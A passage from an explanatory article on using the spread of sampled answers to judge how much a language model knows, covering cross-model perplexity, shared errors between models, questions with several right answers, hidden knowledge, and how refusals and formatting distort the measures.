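On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy, and it did better in 12 of 15 model pairs. The largest gains came where a model's own uncertainty was useless. For OLMo-7B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, while cross-model perplexity with Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier had 0.90. The size of the accuracy gap between the verifier and the model it checked made no clear difference on MMLU, so the verifier didn't have to be much stronger.

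Results on TriviaQA were mixed. For answers by Llama-3-8B, the model's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.89, while cross-model perplexity had 0.77 with Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier and 0.83 with Mistral-7B. A related score, the verifier's average uncertainty over the answer, had 0.88 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.92 with Mistral-7B. A user without labels would not know in advance which score to trust.

The average of 0.59 is also a weak baseline because it comes from a single answer rather than repeated sampling. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that semantic entropy can do better, as can having the verifier write its own answer and comparing the two. Those methods take ten to a hundred times more computation per question. The main advantages of cross-model perplexity are therefore that it needs less computation and can catch some errors that one model alone would always repeat. It also works on models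 that return only text, since it needs probabilities only from the verifier.

A second model helps less when both models make the same mistakes. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong in 159 of 4,264 shared cases. The researchers calculated that the models would share 45 errors if they failed independently, so the observed number is about 3.5 times as high. But the 45 appears to cover shared errors of every kind, and there were 282 of those, so a like-for-like ratio would be about 6.

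Hard questions and mistakes in the answer key can produce shared errors even if the models have nothing else in common. But the overlap is large whatever its cause. If the two models erred about equally often, each made roughly 440 errors in these cases, and nearly two-thirds of those errors were on questions that the other model also got wrong. The much lower figure of 9.6% from Tan and colleagues comes from older models and open-ended questions, where two models have many more ways to be wrong. Similar training may also contribute to the overlap. Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' responses to the same open-ended request, and warned that combining models may add less variety than users expect.

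Gorbett and Jana tested their score on single answers and as a way to decide when to pass a question to a stronger model, but not as a way to rank models on a topic. Ranking would add a problem, because a verifier may assign higher probability to answers from a closely related model than to equally good answers from an unrelated one. Comparing several models would therefore require a verifier unrelated to all of them, or several verifiers from different families.

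## High spread without ignorance

High spread can also make a model that knows a topic look ignorant of it. This is unlikely on a factual question with one right answer and one way of writing it. If no answer makes up more than 40% of a model's samples, the right answer can't either, so at least 60% of the samples are wrong. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Illusion of Certainty*.

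Even then, a quiz may not reveal the errors. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each. If each answer is a single token, the model would still get the question right on Simione's quiz, because he ran it at a temperature of 0, where a model gives its most likely answer. Spread matches knowledge even less closely when a question has several right answers, or when a model words one answer in many ways or declines to answer.

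### Questions with several right answers

Two models are each asked 100 times to name a river in France. Model A answers "Seine" 50 times, "Loire" 30 times and "Rhône" 20 times. Model B answers "Thames" 50 times, "Danube" 30 times and "Tiber" 20 times. A is always right and B is always wrong, but both sets of answers have an entropy of 1.03 nats. If the embedding treats the names as unrelated, both also have a response dispersion of 3.

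Researchers call variation that comes from the question aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity. If p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's, then

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric part, and it is zero when only one answer is right. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part. It is zero if the model's distribution p matches the true distribution p* and grows as the two differ more. Repeated sampling reveals only p. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for any p, one possible true distribution would give the model no epistemic uncertainty and another would give it a lot. No measure of spread can therefore distinguish A from B without information about which rivers are in France.

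To test this on real questions, they estimated p* by counting how often Wikipedia supported each right answer. For a question about one component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. They did this for 468 questions from *MAQA* (2024), a collection of questions with several right answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous ones. They then checked, for pairs of questions, how often the one with higher semantic entropy also had higher epistemic uncertainty. Guessing would give 50%. Across six models, the rate was 73–91% on TriviaQA but only 52–59% on the MAQA questions and 57–67% on the AmbigQA ones.

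This definition of ignorance is stricter than marking answers right or wrong. If a model is asked to name one part of the fire triangle and always answers "heat", it has high epistemic uncertainty because it never says "fuel" or "oxygen", even though every answer is correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) judged models by whether their answers were right, using 539 pairs of related questions written for the study. One question in each pair accepts several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and the other adds a clue that leaves only one.

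The table shows how well semantic entropy identified wrong answers. The score measures how much accuracy improves as a user discards the most uncertain answers. It is 0 if discarding answers at random would work as well, and 1 if every wrong answer is discarded before any correct one.

| Model | Accuracy, one right answer → several | Score, one right answer → several |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% → 76% | 0.61 → 0.64 |
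| Gemma-3-12B | 69% → 77% | 0.61 → 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 65% → 71% | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88% → 85% | 0.74 → 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% → 92% | 0.45 → 0.25 |

The two most accurate models had the largest drops, probably because a strong model's answers vary mostly among right answers, while a weaker model's answers still include many errors. The scores for the strong models are less certain, since GPT-4.1 got only 44 of the multiple-answer questions wrong. But if the pattern is real, spread on questions with several right answers is least informative for the models that know most.

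Other evidence is more favourable. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that the original MAQA study found entropy and consistency remained robust when questions had several answers. The results may differ because that study asked models for all the right answers at once. A model that knows the fire triangle can list heat, fuel and oxygen every time, so the number of right answers no longer creates spread.

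Vague questions can have the opposite effect. Goloburda and colleagues also wrote a version of each question that left out a crucial detail, so nobody could answer it without asking for more information. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time. They usually settled on one interpretation, and their uncertainty was lower than on the questions they got wrong.

Ambiguity is also common in ordinary quizzes. About 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, according to labels that Staliūnaitė and colleagues produced with a language model. One question in AmbigQA is what it is called "when you mix up the letters of a word", and the answer could be an anagram or dyslexia. On ambiguous questions, the error rate changed little with semantic entropy. Semantic entropy also did little to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones, with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56 for Llama-3.1-8B.

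### Variation in opinions

Simione's opinion prompt is an extreme case, because every answer is acceptable and there is no true distribution to compare the model with. If we used the distribution of people's actual favourites as p*, a model that matched it perfectly would have no epistemic uncertainty, yet its answers would be as spread out as people's. A model that always answered "magma" would have no spread but a large epistemic error.

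Using the same prompt for every model cancels out the variation due to the question only if all the models reproduce the same share of that variation. Post-training removes much more of it from some models than from others, so a dispersion of 3 for one model and 25 for another may mean only that the second kept more of the natural variety.

### One answer in many wordings

Right answers that differ only in order can also look like disagreement. The table compares possible answers to Simione's question about the countries that share Victoria Falls, and to one about the film in which Bill Murray drove an "ectomobile". It uses Simione's edit similarity, with all answers in lower case.

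| Two answers | Exact matching | Edit similarity | Grouping by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zambia and zimbabwe", "zimbabwe and zambia" | Different | 0.68 | Same |
| "zambia and zimbabwe", "zambia and namibia" | Different | 0.76 | Different |
| "ghostbusters", "the answer is ghostbusters 1984" | Different | 0.56 | Usually the same |

The wrong answer "zambia and namibia" has a higher edit similarity to "zambia and zimbabwe" than "zimbabwe and zambia" does. If a model gives each order of the correct answer half the time, exact matching gives an agreement of 50% and an entropy of 0.69 nats, while grouping by meaning gives an agreement of 100% and an entropy of zero. But grouping by meaning can also fail. In the last row, a strict program might separate the answers because "ghostbusters" alone doesn't imply the year.

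Wording matters less when answers are one word long. With longer answers, it can distort a comparison between models, because the programs that measure similarity work better on some models' answers than on others. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the best program's scores for reading-comprehension answers had a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings for Llama but only 0.66 for Mistral, whose answers were more than twice as long.

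### Facts that sampling rarely brings out

A model can also store a fact that almost never appears in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 1,700 questions about facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They drew 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and added the correct answer if it was missing. A language model then marked each answer right or wrong.

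Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge with K, the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. The internal score comes from a simple classifier they trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal state. A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher with the internal score than with any external one.

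One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, for a K of 0.375, while the internal classifier did so in all eight, for a K of 1. "Volvo Buses", the answer in the key, never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

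On average, K was 40% higher with the internal score than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But on 9% of all the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. These percentages are sensitive to grading mistakes, since one wrong label can create or destroy a perfect ranking. Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models because of the cost.

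A quiz would also mark Gemma wrong on the Volvo question, so hidden knowledge doesn't count against spread as a substitute for topic accuracy. Hidden knowledge can also occur with low spread, since Gemma would mostly have repeated "BMW". But the experiment limits what a user can conclude from high spread, because the model may lack the facts, or it may have stored them and be unable to produce them when asked directly.

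Reasoning before answering can bring out some of these facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared three models with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the models gave the right answer at least once on more questions, and for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, the share answered correctly at least once nearly doubled. Part of the gain came from the extra computation alone. Filling the reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think." raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the same set from 20.6% to 26.2%.

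The least accurate of the three models gained the most from reasoning, so comparing models without it may exaggerate how much they will differ when a user runs them with reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models designed for reasoning had stored but did not know when answering directly, and that it made their right answers more consistent. Anyone measuring spread should therefore use the reasoning setting of the intended application.

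### Refusals and extra text

Measures of spread count a refusal as another answer. Suppose a model answers "magma" 80 times and apologizes 20 times for having no favourites, wording each apology differently. If the embedding treats all the wordings as unrelated, the squared singular values are one 80 and twenty 1s. The 80 and fifteen of the 1s make up 95% of the total, so the response dispersion is 16. Without the apologies it would be 1. A real embedding would place the apologies close together and give a dispersion between 1 and 16. Grouping answers by meaning would merge the apologies, reducing the entropy from 1.10 to 0.50 nats.

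A model that declines all 100 times with the same sentence has a response dispersion of 1, the lowest possible. It can therefore look like an expert under Simione's rule, which would rank it above nearly every model that answers the question. Refusing only occasionally can instead make a model look ignorant.

Added explanations raise spread in the same way as varied apologies, and may account for some of the high counts for Codellama-70b and Mixtral-8x7b. Simione's prompt could have caused some of these failures, because its last sentence is garbled ("Do not response with the...") and weaker models may be more likely to misread it. Goloburda and colleagues used a more explicit prompt, asking for one short sentence of plain text and banning phrases such as "here is" and "let's". None of their five models refused an answerable question, but the typical length of answers still differed between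 models. Refusals are probably more common when a chatbot is asked for its personal favourite.

On factual questions, a refusal can be a sign that a model doesn't know the answer, and discarding refusals loses that information. Calderon and colleagues scored each set of eight answers by dividing the number of right answers by the total of right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals and partial answers. By this formula, one right answer and seven refusals give a score of 100%. The omission made little difference in their test, where fewer than 5% of responses fell outside the right and wrong categories, but it would inflate the score of a model that often declines to answer.

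### Checks before comparing models

Reading the answers catches many of these problems, and a hundred one-word answers take only a few minutes to read. The user should sort them into usable answers, refusals, answers in the wrong format and failed requests, and report how many of each there are. Simione's quiz produced 13,888 answers instead of 13,970 because some requests were dropped or returned a server error. Error messages left among the opinion answers would change the count.

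The user can next recalculate the spread from only the usable answers, after merging trivial variants such as "eruption" and "eruptions". The comparison should use the same number of answers from each model, because the spread depends on sample size. If one model has 60 usable answers and the other has 100, the user can draw 60 at random from the larger set. If the ranking then reverses, the original difference came from refusals or formatting. If a model gives very few usable answers, the user needs a clearer prompt before comparing it with another model.

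With factual questions, someone also has to check that each has only one right answer. A language model can do much of the rewriting for questions that have several. Goloburda and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite 592 such questions to have one answer each. Human checkers accepted 497 of the rewrites unchanged and another 67 after edits.

The user should also try several prompts and report the result for each. For volcanoes, the prompts could ask for a favourite thing to discuss, the most important idea and the first thing to teach a beginner. If model A has counts of 3, 5 and 4 and model B has 9, 4 and 12, the averages of 4 and 8.3 don't show that B did better on the second prompt. On factual questions, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing on accuracy in 104 comparisons. Opinion prompts may be less stable, because they have no right answer to keep the responses the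 same when the wording changes.

One of the prompts should be about an unrelated topic. In Simione's data, such prompts predicted quiz scores just as well as prompts on the quiz's own topic did. If A's answers on sudoku are also less varied than B's by a similar margin, the difference on volcanoes is not evidence that A knows more about volcanoes.
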